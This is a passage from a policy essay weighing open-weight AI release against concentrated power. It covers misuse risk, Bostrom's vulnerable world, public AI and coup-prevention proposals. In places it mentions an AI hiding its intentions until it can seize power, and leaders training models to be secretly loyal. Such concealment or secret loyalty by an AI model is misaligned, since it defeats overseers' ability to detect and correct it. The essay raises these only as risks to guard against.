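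People who hold a model's weights also differ in skill. Downloading a model doesn't give anyone a laboratory, and Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, counts only people who could both make a weapon and deliver it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Models*, complains that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague, and wants them to specify six things before testing a model: the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. The same model might be very useful to a funded group with a year to work but useless to an amateur with a weekend.

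Defences can reduce risk as much as vetting can. If they stopped 99 attacks in 100, everyone could keep the model at the same 1% risk, though that would be hard to achieve. Determining whether release strengthens defenders enough to offset the help it gives attackers requires evidence beyond the formula.

A release's *marginal risk* also matters, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do by other means. This risk is greatest when few people have the ability to do that harm. In Sotos' example, one more capable person shortens civilisation's median lifespan by 28 days if 3,000 people already have the ability, but by less than seven hours if 30,000 do.

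Finally, this use of the formula covers only the danger from criminals. Someone who fears concentrated power could also apply it to those who still have the model after everyone else has lost access. If five organisations controlled the best AI, and each had a one in ten chance of trying to seize power with it, the chance that at least one would try is about 41%. Like the 63%, this figure is invented. But a case for restriction is incomplete if it includes the risk from criminals and leaves out the risk from the remaining holders.

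### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* provides the philosophical background to the fear of a single attacker. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main illustration is an imagined history in which a nuclear bomb needs only a battery, some metal and a piece of glass, so millions of people can build one. Some would do it out of hatred, delusion or greed, or just to see what would happen, and Bostrom thinks many cities would be destroyed. Humanity avoided this because a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Nobody knew in advance that physics would make bombs so hard to build.

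His hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably prevent crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade.

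A technology can be a black ball by making moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years if they could use that year to make a germ that killed billions. This is why people who worry about open weights so often discuss biology.

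Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. According to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and he pointed to the dangers of relying too much on governance.

Bostrom thinks that general protection against "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, would take real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. A government with that power could crush any opposition, so measures to stop lone attackers could produce the concentration of power that advocates of open weights fear.

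But Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, and one of them closely resembles hosted AI. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anybody being able to buy a machine that makes it. Restricting a hosted model means supervising a few providers, but once a dangerous model is public, a government that wants to prevent attacks has to watch millions of users. So a release meant to protect citizens from the state could give the state a reason to search their computers. This argument applies only to models dangerous enough to justify such measures, and most are not.

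### What Anthropic proposes

Amodei shares the fear of a single attacker but opposes banning open-weight models. In the statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He considers open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the compute needed to run them and are valuable to businesses, developers and researchers.

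He worries less about criminals than about authoritarian governments, and he considers China's the most capable of these. He fears they will build better models than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. That danger doesn't depend on whether they publish the weights. The most dangerous model, he wrote, might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and its security ministry.

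His secondary concern is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have serious alignment problems (roughly, that they will pursue aims their developers didn't intend). He thinks open weights may carry a higher risk here, for the reasons given above. But he sees no point in forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

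Amodei proposes three measures instead. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stop the smuggling. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the American frontier. And every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

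He agrees with the industry's open letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses, strengthen competition. He rejects its claims that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case, as he thinks the American COVID vaccine programme showed. He presents this as a worry that testing should settle.

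The statement doesn't explain what should happen when a model fails testing. A hosted model could pass because of its filters and monitoring while an equally capable open model fails because it has neither, so mandatory testing could keep the best open models off the market without any law against open weights. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, found the statement ambiguous for a similar reason. He says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and Amodei called them a public good only if they lack such abilities.

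Amodei also relies a little too much on testing. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, nobody has yet set out what level of risk would be unacceptable in an open-weight model. Regulators would have to choose that level themselves, and their choice would decide how much AI the public may own.

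Anthropic would gain from strict limits on open release. Critics including Trump administration adviser David Sacks warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Yoav Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, and his research depends on open models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), he sees self-interest on every side but thinks the safety reasons are still valid. He writes that safeguards on hosted models are imperfect, but he compares releasing a model openly to leaving a pistol on the table instead of locking it in the cabinet.

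### Whether to wait for a first disaster

In an August 2026 essay, Alexander accepts most of the argument about criminals but still advises against a pre-emptive ban. He thinks people hate paying to prepare for a disaster, but demand action after a first small one and often overdo it. He therefore argues that campaigners should use their limited influence on dangers that give no warning. AI takeover is one, because an AI clever enough to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready.

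He expects that if criminals use open models for hacking, companies will lose billions of dollars and the government will ban the models long before the internet collapses. He is more frightened of biological attacks but notes that most bioterrorists are very bad at it. In the incidents on Wikipedia's list that didn't involve a state, the median number of deaths is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. Somebody's anthrax letters will then kill two people instead of one, and governments will panic and "ban everything". He adds that a ban in the meantime would deprive people of the benefits of owning AI, and that campaigners for it would probably lose anyway.

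Alexander acknowledges the biggest weakness in his argument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase.

Suppose models take a year to go from slightly helpful to catastrophic, and a noticeable AI-assisted biological attack happens on average once every five years. The chance that no such attack gives warning during that year is then about 82%. Alexander replies that AI will also make attacks more frequent, but even at one a year the chance of no warning is about 37%. For hacking, with many attacks every week, it is practically zero. These rates are illustrative, but the gap between hacking and biology is so wide that it would remain even if the rates changed a lot.

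A year may also be an overestimate. AISI reports that two hosted models released in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing. Its tests don't show whether open models will make similar jumps, or whether ability in biology will follow the same pattern, but they are a reason not to rely on slow, steady progress.

Alexander's second answer is that hacking alone will get people's attention. It may, but a government alarmed by hacking might just tell companies to improve their security. The Hugging Face break-in, which he cites to show politicians reacting after the event, doesn't fit his theory very well. OpenAI disclosed the break-in in the week before Amodei's statement, according to the Indian Express, and by 4 August the White House had reportedly exempted open-weight models from its voluntary tests. The comparison is imperfect, since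 OpenAI's own models did the hacking and an open model helped with the investigation.

Open weights also make warnings harder to notice. A company that hosts a model may see a customer try and fail to make a weapon. When the model runs on a private machine, nobody else sees the failed attempts, and after a small attack investigators may never learn that AI was involved.

Even a clear warning might come too late, because a ban can't recall files that people have already downloaded. Bostrom makes the same point by imagining that nuclear weapons were easy to make with glass. After a few cities had burned, he writes, governments could probably find the will to ban glass, but pieces of it would still be scattered everywhere. A ban on open models after a first attack would mainly stop future releases. Such a ban would help if the models already in circulation could be used to kill a few people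 but not millions, and if China, whose companies make the best open models, joined in.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a LessWrong essay from mid-2025, also advises against campaigning, but it doesn't expect a small disaster to come first as a warning. It estimates that releasing models that can significantly help amateurs with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Nearly all of that comes from a small chance, "somewhat more than 0.1% per year", of a pandemic like COVID, which it says killed about 30 million. (Pandemics of that size alone would average 100,000 deaths a year only if the chance were nearer 0.3%.) If the risk does come mostly from rare disasters that could kill millions, waiting for a small one first is a bad plan.

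The essay opposes a campaign because open models help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do. It argues that these effects lower the larger risks of AI takeover and coups. It still recommends that developers filter virology out of the training data and press for screening of DNA orders. It also concludes that release would do more harm than good once models could greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help.

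Alexander's case for waiting is therefore good when applied to hacking but weak when applied to biology. Hacking will probably give plenty of warning, and most of the damage can be repaired, but a pandemic might come with no warning. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that restrictions should depend on how irreversible a step is and how much danger people have demonstrated. By that rule, the developer of a model shown to be capable of helping an amateur make a pandemic virus might still offer it through a monitored service without releasing the weights.

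## The case for dividing control without releasing every model

A company that keeps a dangerous model on a monitored service can stop criminals from using it, but the company still has the model, and everyone else needs its permission to use it. Many people who dislike that arrangement doubt that publishing the weights would change it much. They fear concentrated power as much as Gladstein or Konwinski does, but they think it comes mostly from resources that a release doesn't provide, such as data centres, training data and money. They would rather divide control over AI among several institutions that can stop one another.

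### What a release leaves in the same hands

David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker made this case in their 2023 paper *Open (For Business)*. An essay published by the AI Now Institute draws on it to argue that a few large technology companies control access to the best AI, and that open source won't fix this by itself. Competitors need not only a model but also data and compute, which are scarce and expensive. The essay also warns of *openwashing*, in which a company uses open source's good reputation to strengthen its own position.

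Openness can help the companies it is supposed to restrain. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) cites a worry raised by Widder and his co-authors that volunteers who write tests, tools and fine-tuning methods think they are building something shared, while the makers of closed models profit from the results. Many of these volunteers now write software with hosted coding assistants such as Claude Code, because a subscription is the cheapest way to use the best models. Their instructions and corrections give the assistant's maker valuable training data. People who run open models privately produce similar data, but it stays scattered across their machines, where no open project can use it.

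Tan and colleagues call weights "inert" without the computers and engineers needed to use them. They compare a very large open model to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue is so big that nobody can find anything without hiring a guide.

Download records partly support these critics. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads. Thousands of people then began adapting Stable Diffusion, a newly released open image generator. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty grew from 20% to more than 50%, while the share going to companies of every kind fell from about 70% to 37%. So releases spread the work of making and adapting models, an effect the critics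 tend to underrate.

In 2025 concentration started to rise again. Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, accounted for 14% of recent downloads. China's total share, 17.1%, passed America's 15.8% for the first time. Developers also became more secretive. Models with available training data made up 79% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% by 2025.

The sizes of the models people download fit the argument about compute. The average rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few users have moved on to enormous models, and the typical download is about as small as before. (The median makes things look worse than they are for anyone who wants a chatbot, because about half of these downloads are of models that sort or search text and images and don't write anything.)

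Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since a cloud company can download a model once and serve it to a million people. Longpre and colleagues cite other research estimating that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. If that is right, providers can still revoke most people's access to AI, however many times open models have been downloaded. This counts against the claim that publishing weights has already taken power away from the large providers, though open weights could still serve as insurance.

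### Publicly funded AI

Tan and colleagues want governments, universities and non-profits to supply what a model release leaves out. They propose *public AI*, in which public money would pay for running and improving models as well as training them, publicly accountable institutions would host them, and everyone could use and adapt the results. An earlier paper, *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023), suggests three forms this could take: a public option alongside private services, a national AI agency comparable to a national health service, or library-like organisations where people choose among many models.

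Some of this exists already. A non-profit called the Public AI Inference Utility runs Switzerland's open Apertus model on donated computers in several countries, so people can use it for free without owning the hardware. The OpenEuroLLM project brings together 20 European institutions to train fully open models with more than 10 million hours of processor time on public supercomputers. Tan and colleagues admit that the models so far are "unremarkable" beside Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi. Earlier European projects divided the available computing among so many national languages that none had enough to reach the frontier. A better precedent is LAION, a non-profit that trained on public supercomputers. In January 2026 people downloaded its audio model about 14 million times, compared with 6 million for one of Meta's popular Llama models, though an audio model is a much smaller project than a frontier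 chatbot.

A government could switch off public AI by ending its funding, and donors could withdraw their computers. A government could also interfere more subtly, by controlling who gets priority. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) compares a public AI utility to an electricity grid, which has to budget a scarce resource and decide whom to serve first. It calls for rules that stop rich users from getting better service than everyone else. But an office that can set priorities to help poor users could also use that power against the government's critics.

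Tan and colleagues call capture "a valid concern", but reply that public institutions produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope, and that bodies such as the physics laboratory CERN show how to design against capture. GPS is an awkward example, because the American military runs it and deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000. CERN is a better one, since many governments pay for it and none controls it alone. Tan and colleagues mention a similar plan for AI, modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus, with many national bodies each organised as a public utility. Users are better protected if the utility runs open-weight models, because other services can offer the same models, so this version of public AI depends on continued releases.

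### Whether open weights end in state control

In March, Dean Ball called open weights an insurance policy. By July he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures. After Kimi K3 appeared, he wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. He meant that the state would end up providing AI as infrastructure. He also called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress by discouraging investment. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* quotes that remark and adds that Ball personally supports open models.

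Ball explained the economic reasoning behind this more clearly in something he wrote in June, which Willison (2026) quotes. He argued that a laboratory earns back most of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and its profit margins shrink. If someone gives away a model that is nearly as good during those months, the laboratory earns less, and investors have less reason to pay for the next one. Once private investors lose interest, the state may be the only buyer left.

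Kristian Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that "a commodity is not communism". Linux, a free operating system, does much of what Windows does, and private companies built Android and much of the cloud business on it. Stout also sees a contradiction in Ball's position. If customers will pay extra for frontier models, free models are no threat to the frontier, and if they won't, they have decided that frontier models aren't worth the price.

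This argument is a little hasty. Customers might gladly pay for a frontier model for four months, but the developer might need eight to recover its costs. Linux is also a weak comparison because it grew from many small contributions, whereas an AI developer must pay for a huge training run before anyone can use the model.

Ball made that last point to Coin Center, which answered that the internet also required vast spending on cables, routers and data centres. Its protocols stayed open, and the profits moved to infrastructure, services and applications. Coin Center concedes that some laboratories may be unable to pay for their next model by selling access to the current one, but says this doesn't mean nobody will pay for the next model.

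But unlike the owner of an undersea cable, who can charge for its use, a developer can't charge people who run its weights at home. The most likely private funders are companies that sell what a free model needs, such as chips, hosting and software. Those sales give them a reason to keep investing, which is a good answer to Ball's claim about where open weights lead. This funding is less reassuring for Widder and his co-authors, because chipmakers and cloud companies would then decide which open models exist.

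Ball's fear is reasonable if a single ministry runs the only good model, since the same government would also command the police. It is much less reasonable if control is divided among a dozen public bodies that answer to different governments. Ball himself had suggested in March that sovereign wealth funds, which belong to states, might pay for open models.

### Models run by libraries

In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Allison Stanger (2026) trusts neither the companies nor federal officials to run AI. She objects to the companies' private decisions and the federal government's secret testing rules, and wants civic organisations to build an alternative.

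The first is *tiered access*, in which ordinary capabilities are open to all and dangerous ones only to users who meet set conditions. Stanger would require those users to prove who and where they are, as with a driver's licence. The second is privacy. An operator should be able to prove what software it is running without being able to read what users do with it, which Apple's private cloud service already does. Third, the system should be a federation of local organisations, so that no company controls all of it. Fourth, people should be able to take their history with an assistant to another provider, as they take a phone number to a new carrier. Stanger thinks this last property makes the others enforceable, because it lets people leave a provider.

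The basic unit of the federation is a small AI system called a *Kami*. She takes the idea from Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang and the Oxford researcher Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green. A county historical society might have one that answers questions about a century of local deeds and newspapers, citing the box and folder for each answer. Residents could correct its mistakes. Its charter would limit its compute and expire after three years unless the society's board renewed it. Public libraries would be natural hosts because America's roughly 9,000 library systems are locally controlled and already share catalogues without a company in charge.

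Stanger estimates that 100 to 150 founding institutions would cost $1–1.5 billion over three years, and the full national system $50–75 billion over five. The full system would therefore cost $10–15 billion a year, about 2% of the $700 billion she says the big cloud companies will spend on infrastructure in 2026.

She says "none of this is hypothetical", but her evidence is two cases of online public deliberation. In 2024 Taiwan's government asked 447 citizens, chosen to represent the population, to deliberate online about fake investment advertisements, and it then wrote their concerns into law. In Warren County, Kentucky, nearly 8,000 residents answered an online question about the county's future. These cases show that large groups can deliberate productively over the internet, but not that a library board can run an AI system or that a system with capped compute could restrain a government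 whose AI has no cap.

By design, each board could switch off its own Kami. A government that paid for the national system could stop paying, and a state could suspend someone's licence to use the dangerous tier, as it can a driver's licence. Stanger answers that the licence would establish identity without demanding allegiance, and that philanthropists could fund the first stage. A library user cut off by one board could also go to another. These answers work for the ordinary tier, but they leave open who would protect a government's critic if the government refused them a licence for the dangerous tier.

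### Sharing the most dangerous capabilities

The research group Forethought is concerned with models that nobody should publish. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and his co-authors note that the surest way to stop a small group from having exclusive use of a powerful AI is to give it to everyone. Some capabilities are too dangerous for that, but they think it is also very dangerous for a single actor to have them. They therefore recommend a different set of holders for each capability:

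| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Developing weapons | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing development and use |
| Hacking | At first, only those who secure critical systems, with several parties watching how they use it |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategic planning | Usually everyone; if that is too risky, then employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

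Auditors would get the AI research capability because a company's leaders could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and people with much weaker tools would probably not find out. Giving strategic planning capabilities to all political parties would prevent a president from being the only politician with a superhuman adviser. Forethought also wants AI systems to alert independent bodies if someone asks them for help with a coup.

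If these outsiders use the model on the developer's own computers, the developer can cut them off when they are most needed, and a government can order it to. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but replies that one person alone cannot remove some of them, such as legislative oversight or contract terms built into the software, and that the others become harder to remove once established. It adds that some leaders may think of seizing power only when they see an easy chance. This argument is persuasive about opportunists, but a leader who already controls the legislature has less to fear from its oversight.

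### When a few holders are enough

Sharing a model among more people doesn't help much if somebody can stop or coerce all of them at once. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic declined to release its most capable model publicly and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger objects that one company made this decision alone. The arrangement was also a weak way of dividing control, because Anthropic could have ended access for all the partners.

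When several organisations hold a powerful model, their independence matters more than their number. Suppose, for illustration, that five organisations hold the model, a power grab needs all five, and each has a 10% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that all five join is 0.1 to the power of 5, or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that one government coerces all five into joining. The risk is then at least 5%, which is 5,000 times as high.

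If each of *n* holders would independently join a power grab willingly with probability *p*, and someone coerces them all with probability *c*, the risk that they all take part is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ. Adding holders shrinks the second term but does not change *c*.

| Illustrative assumptions | Chance that a power grab gets the holders it needs |
|---|---|
| Five independent holders, all needed | 0.001% |
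| Five independent holders, any three enough | 0.9% |
| Five independent holders, any one enough | 41% |
| Five holders, all needed, and one government may coerce them all | 5% |
| Fifty holders, all needed, and one government may coerce them all | 5% |
| Five holders, all needed, with three under one government and two under another, each of which may coerce its own | 0.3% |

Going from five holders to fifty barely changes the risk if they all answer to the same government, but placing two of the five under a different government cuts it to about a seventeenth. When Forethought wrote in April 2025, every frontier developer was in the United States, so American officials could in principle have pressured all of them. Forethought recommends supporting frontier development and chip supply in several countries, and buying military AI from several suppliers. Foreign holders add less independence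 if they rent computers from the same American company, or if all the holders use copies of one model with a hidden flaw.

The third row is the worst because in that case any holder can succeed alone. Sharing a capability makes people safer only if each holder can stop the others, which requires enough compute to match them or legal authority that the others will obey. Even if a million people have copies of a publicly released model, the risk in this calculation doesn't fall unless their refusal would stop something.

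### Deciding model by model

At present, each developer decides for itself which models are safe to publish. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Opus 4 model might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of an R1 model that scored higher on general tests. Özcan and colleagues would tie openness to demonstrated safety, using standards that government safety institutes develop with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Most models would remain open to everyone. Credentialed researchers could download some riskier ones, as they can download medical records from UK Biobank, and others could experiment in a *sandbox*, a controlled environment that keeps the weights out of reach. Downloaded weights could still leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did after a similar restricted release.

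The November 2026 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, divides models into three zones. Developers can publish a green model only if it would still be acceptably safe with its safeguards removed. A yellow model gets a restricted or gradual release, and a red one stays unpublished. The boundaries depend on circumstances, because a country that screens DNA orders and patches its software quickly can tolerate a more capable open model than one that does neither. A model well below the frontier needs only light checks.

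Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 gradually. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through a hosted service, and the company published the weights only after its safety evaluations. Z.AI could have stopped at any time before that last step. Afterwards, sites such as Hugging Face could only have limited further downloads, by removing the file or asking for identification. Defenders of going slowly mainly argue that a developer can always publish a model's weights later but can't recall them once they are out.

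This argument supports caution about crime but has little bearing on power, since a model's owner can use it for years while keeping it closed. Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world may never get access to some future models. They think this might be the safest course, especially if many governments, safety bodies and experts agreed to it.

The *Framework* counts the diffusion of power among the benefits of openness and tells developers to weigh benefits against risks, but its zones depend only on the risks. A developer that keeps using a red-zone model internally becomes the single holder that Forethought most wants to avoid. A regulator that blocks a release for safety reasons should therefore also require the developer to let several independent bodies use the model, preferably on computers that the developer doesn't control.

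## Whether checks on rulers depend on what citizens possess

Some people think regulators and independent bodies restrain rulers only while the public could resist by force, so a plan that relies on such bodies won't reassure them. That belief underlies the strongest versions of the case for open weights. People used to make the same argument about muskets, and political scientists have gathered a fair amount of evidence on whether it is true.

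### From muskets to atom bombs

In January 1788, James Madison was trying to persuade Americans to accept their new constitution. Some feared that the federal government would build up an army and crush the states. In *Federalist, no. 46*, Madison replied that the citizens would far outnumber any such army. He thought no country could keep an army bigger than a hundredth of its population, or about one in twenty-five of the people able to bear arms. For the United States, that meant 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers, who would face nearly half a million armed citizens, or roughly 17 to 20 for every soldier.

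Madison counted on citizens having guns, officers chosen from among themselves, and state governments that they trusted to direct them. He was unsure whether Europeans could overthrow their kings with weapons alone, but he was certain that every tyranny in Europe would soon fall if they also had local governments of their own choosing.

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945), George Orwell argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, but that when it is cheap and simple "the common people have a chance". He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. Craftsmen almost anywhere could make a musket, and he credited it with the success of the American and French revolutions. Only three or four countries could afford to build an atomic bomb, so he expected two or three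 super-states to divide the world and their subjects to lose all hope of revolt.

Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". He thought that if people could have made an atomic bomb as easily as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have ended the centralised police state, but it might also have "plunged us back into barbarism". These two outcomes correspond to Gladstein's hope and Amodei's fear.

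Open-weight models don't fit Orwell's rule neatly. Copying one is cheaper than making a musket, but individuals can't train its successor, and a state with data centres can run far more copies than a citizen can. The rule favours the public if the dominant weapon is the model file, but the state if it is the data centre.

### Why rulers needed so many soldiers

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski developed similar ideas into a theory in his 1954 book *Military Organization and Society*. Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005) quotes his central claim, that military organisation shapes society mainly by distributing "the ability to use violence". Andreski is best known for the *military participation ratio*, roughly the share of a population that serves in its armed forces. (Margulies's *Drafting restraint* uses a similar measure, the military's size relative to society.) Andreski expected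 a high ratio to make societies more equal, and expected more inequality where rulers could easily suppress an unarmed population. He supported this with historical examples from ancient Greece to modern Europe, which are weaker evidence than a statistical test.

His ratio also combines how many people have weapons with how many the government needs, and these matter separately here. A mass army makes both numbers high, so if its soldiers win better treatment, it could be because they are armed or because the government can't do without them.

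*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) examines why governments needed so many soldiers. It compares army sizes across 443 country-years of war, covering thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, an army mostly had to eat what it found on its route, so an army of millions would have starved. After 1859, when France first made major use of trains in its Italian campaign, the great powers' wartime armies were about two million men larger on average. The share of the population under arms rose by about two percentage points, more than the eighteenth-century average of 1.6%.

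After 1970, when cruise missiles and other precision weapons let states attack from far away, that share fell back to roughly its level before the railways. Few great powers fought wars after 1970, so this half of the result is less certain. Onorato and colleagues found no comparable jump after the French Revolution, although many historians trace the mass army to it.

Madison assumed that no army could exceed 1% of the population, but in the twentieth century some countries put more than 10% in uniform. By his ratio, 10% of the population is 40% of everyone able to fight, and no militia could outnumber an army that large seventeen to one. However, such an army is made up of ordinary citizens, and a government that orders it to fire on a crowd may be asking soldiers to shoot their neighbours. Weapons run by AI would remove both Madison's limit on the size of an army and the government's dependence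 on citizens.

The work on mass armies explains their size and doesn't measure democracy, so it can't show that smaller armies make rulers less accountable. That idea also fits poorly with what happened after 1970, when armies shrank and many countries gave up conscription, yet the number of democracies grew a great deal over the next three decades. Democracy may have spread anyway because governments still needed people to work and pay taxes.

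### Armed citizens or needed citizens

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, came closer to separating the two explanations. Governments that force men to fight may give them the vote in return, or they may grant reforms because they fear that the men they have armed and trained will revolt. If governments are bargaining, men should gain the vote mostly during wars, while conscripts are risking their lives. If governments fear revolt, wider democratic reforms should follow as well, mostly just after wars, when the soldiers come home.

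The data start in 1817 and include 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote. Governments extended the vote to more men in 47 of those country-years. In a country without conscription, the chance of an extension in a given year was about 1.5%, whether or not the country was at war. With conscription, it was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. Conscription made no difference to votes for women, whom almost no country conscripted, so a general wartime enthusiasm for reform is less likely to explain the result.

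The evidence gave the threat explanation little support. In 6,317 country-years of authoritarian rule, conscription had no detectable link with a change to democracy, even just after a war. Ingesson and his co-authors conclude that a bargain explains the pattern better. That seems right, though 47 extensions is a small sample, and a government can also fear mutiny during a war, as Russia's had reason to in 1917.

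Studies of private guns test the threat explanation more directly. *Is there a Relationship between Guns and Freedom?* (Kopel, Moody and Nemerov, 2008) compared gun ownership in 59 countries with several ratings of freedom. Kopel is a prominent advocate of gun rights, so he had no motive to understate the connection.

| Countries, in four groups by gun ownership | Guns per 1,000 people | Political and civil freedom (1 is best, 7 is worst) | Freedom from corruption (10 is best) |
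|---|---|---|---|
| Most guns | 388 | 1.93 | 7.09 |
| Second | 145 | 2.80 | 4.35 |
| Third | 81 | 2.53 | 4.75 |
| Fewest guns | 24 | 2.32 | 4.31 |

Of the four groups of countries, the one with the most guns was the freest on average, but among the other three, freedom improved slightly as guns became rarer. Kopel and his co-authors found statistically significant links between guns and low corruption, economic freedom and prosperity. They report no such link for political and civil freedom, the measure closest to Madison's argument. The link with prosperity is not significant without the United States.

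Kopel and his co-authors acknowledge weaknesses in their data. Registers miss illegal guns, and owners lie to pollsters. A survey in Serbia implied that people there owned 750,000 guns, when they had legally registered more than a million. They also acknowledge that the cause could run the other way, because richer people can afford more guns and honest officials issue licences without a bribe.

In *Policy Analysis without Causal Identification* (2012), the political scientist Tom Pepinsky compared gun ownership and *state terror*, meaning political violence by governments against their own people, in up to 168 countries. Countries with more guns had less state terror, but the connection disappeared once he accounted for democracy and wealth. He suggests that Americans are relatively safe from their government because they live in a rich democracy.

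Matt Glassman, the friend whose defence of gun ownership Pepinsky was answering, pointed out that if guns help to keep a country democratic, comparing only equally democratic countries hides part of their effect. Pepinsky agreed that his method couldn't rule this out. Glassman also argued, reasonably, that dictatorships can't put tanks on every street, so they send thugs with clubs and knives, and a householder with a gun might well deter those. The regressions don't refute him, but they make it hard to believe that private guns are a major reason some governments behave better than others.

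Research on uprisings supports the same conclusion. Erica Chenoweth expected to show that violent resistance works better than nonviolent resistance, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019). She and Maria Stephan compiled data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government or free a territory. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), they report that 53% of the major nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

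Their explanation is that unarmed movements attract more people and are better at winning over a government's own supporters, including its police and soldiers. An armed group usually has few active members and gives the government an excuse to shoot. In their book of the same title, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) describe mass support as a way to separate a regime from its main sources of power.

The comparison is observational and may make violence look less effective than it is, because people may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless. Success has also become rarer. In a 2020 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, and only 8% of violent ones. Still, the unarmed movements in the comparison did about twice as well as the armed ones, and they should have done worse if rulers gave way mainly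 to people who could match their weapons.

So a ruler's need for other people's cooperation seems to be a stronger check than citizens' possession of force. Possession still has some effect. Armed movements won about a quarter of the time, and Kopel and his co-authors describe American civil rights workers who kept guns to protect themselves from the Ku Klux Klan. Those guns couldn't have overthrown the government of Alabama, but they kept people alive when the police wouldn't protect them. Privately held AI may be useful in a similarly local way.

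An advocate of ownership could reply that AI might change the weapons themselves. If a cheap drone guided by a downloaded model could destroy a tank, ordinary people might again be able to afford effective weapons, as they could in Orwell's age of the musket. That is possible, but a government can buy far more cheap drones than its citizens can. If even the government had no defence against them, nobody else would either, which is the danger Orwell saw in an atomic bomb as easy to make as an alarm clock.

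### How a coup could do without soldiers

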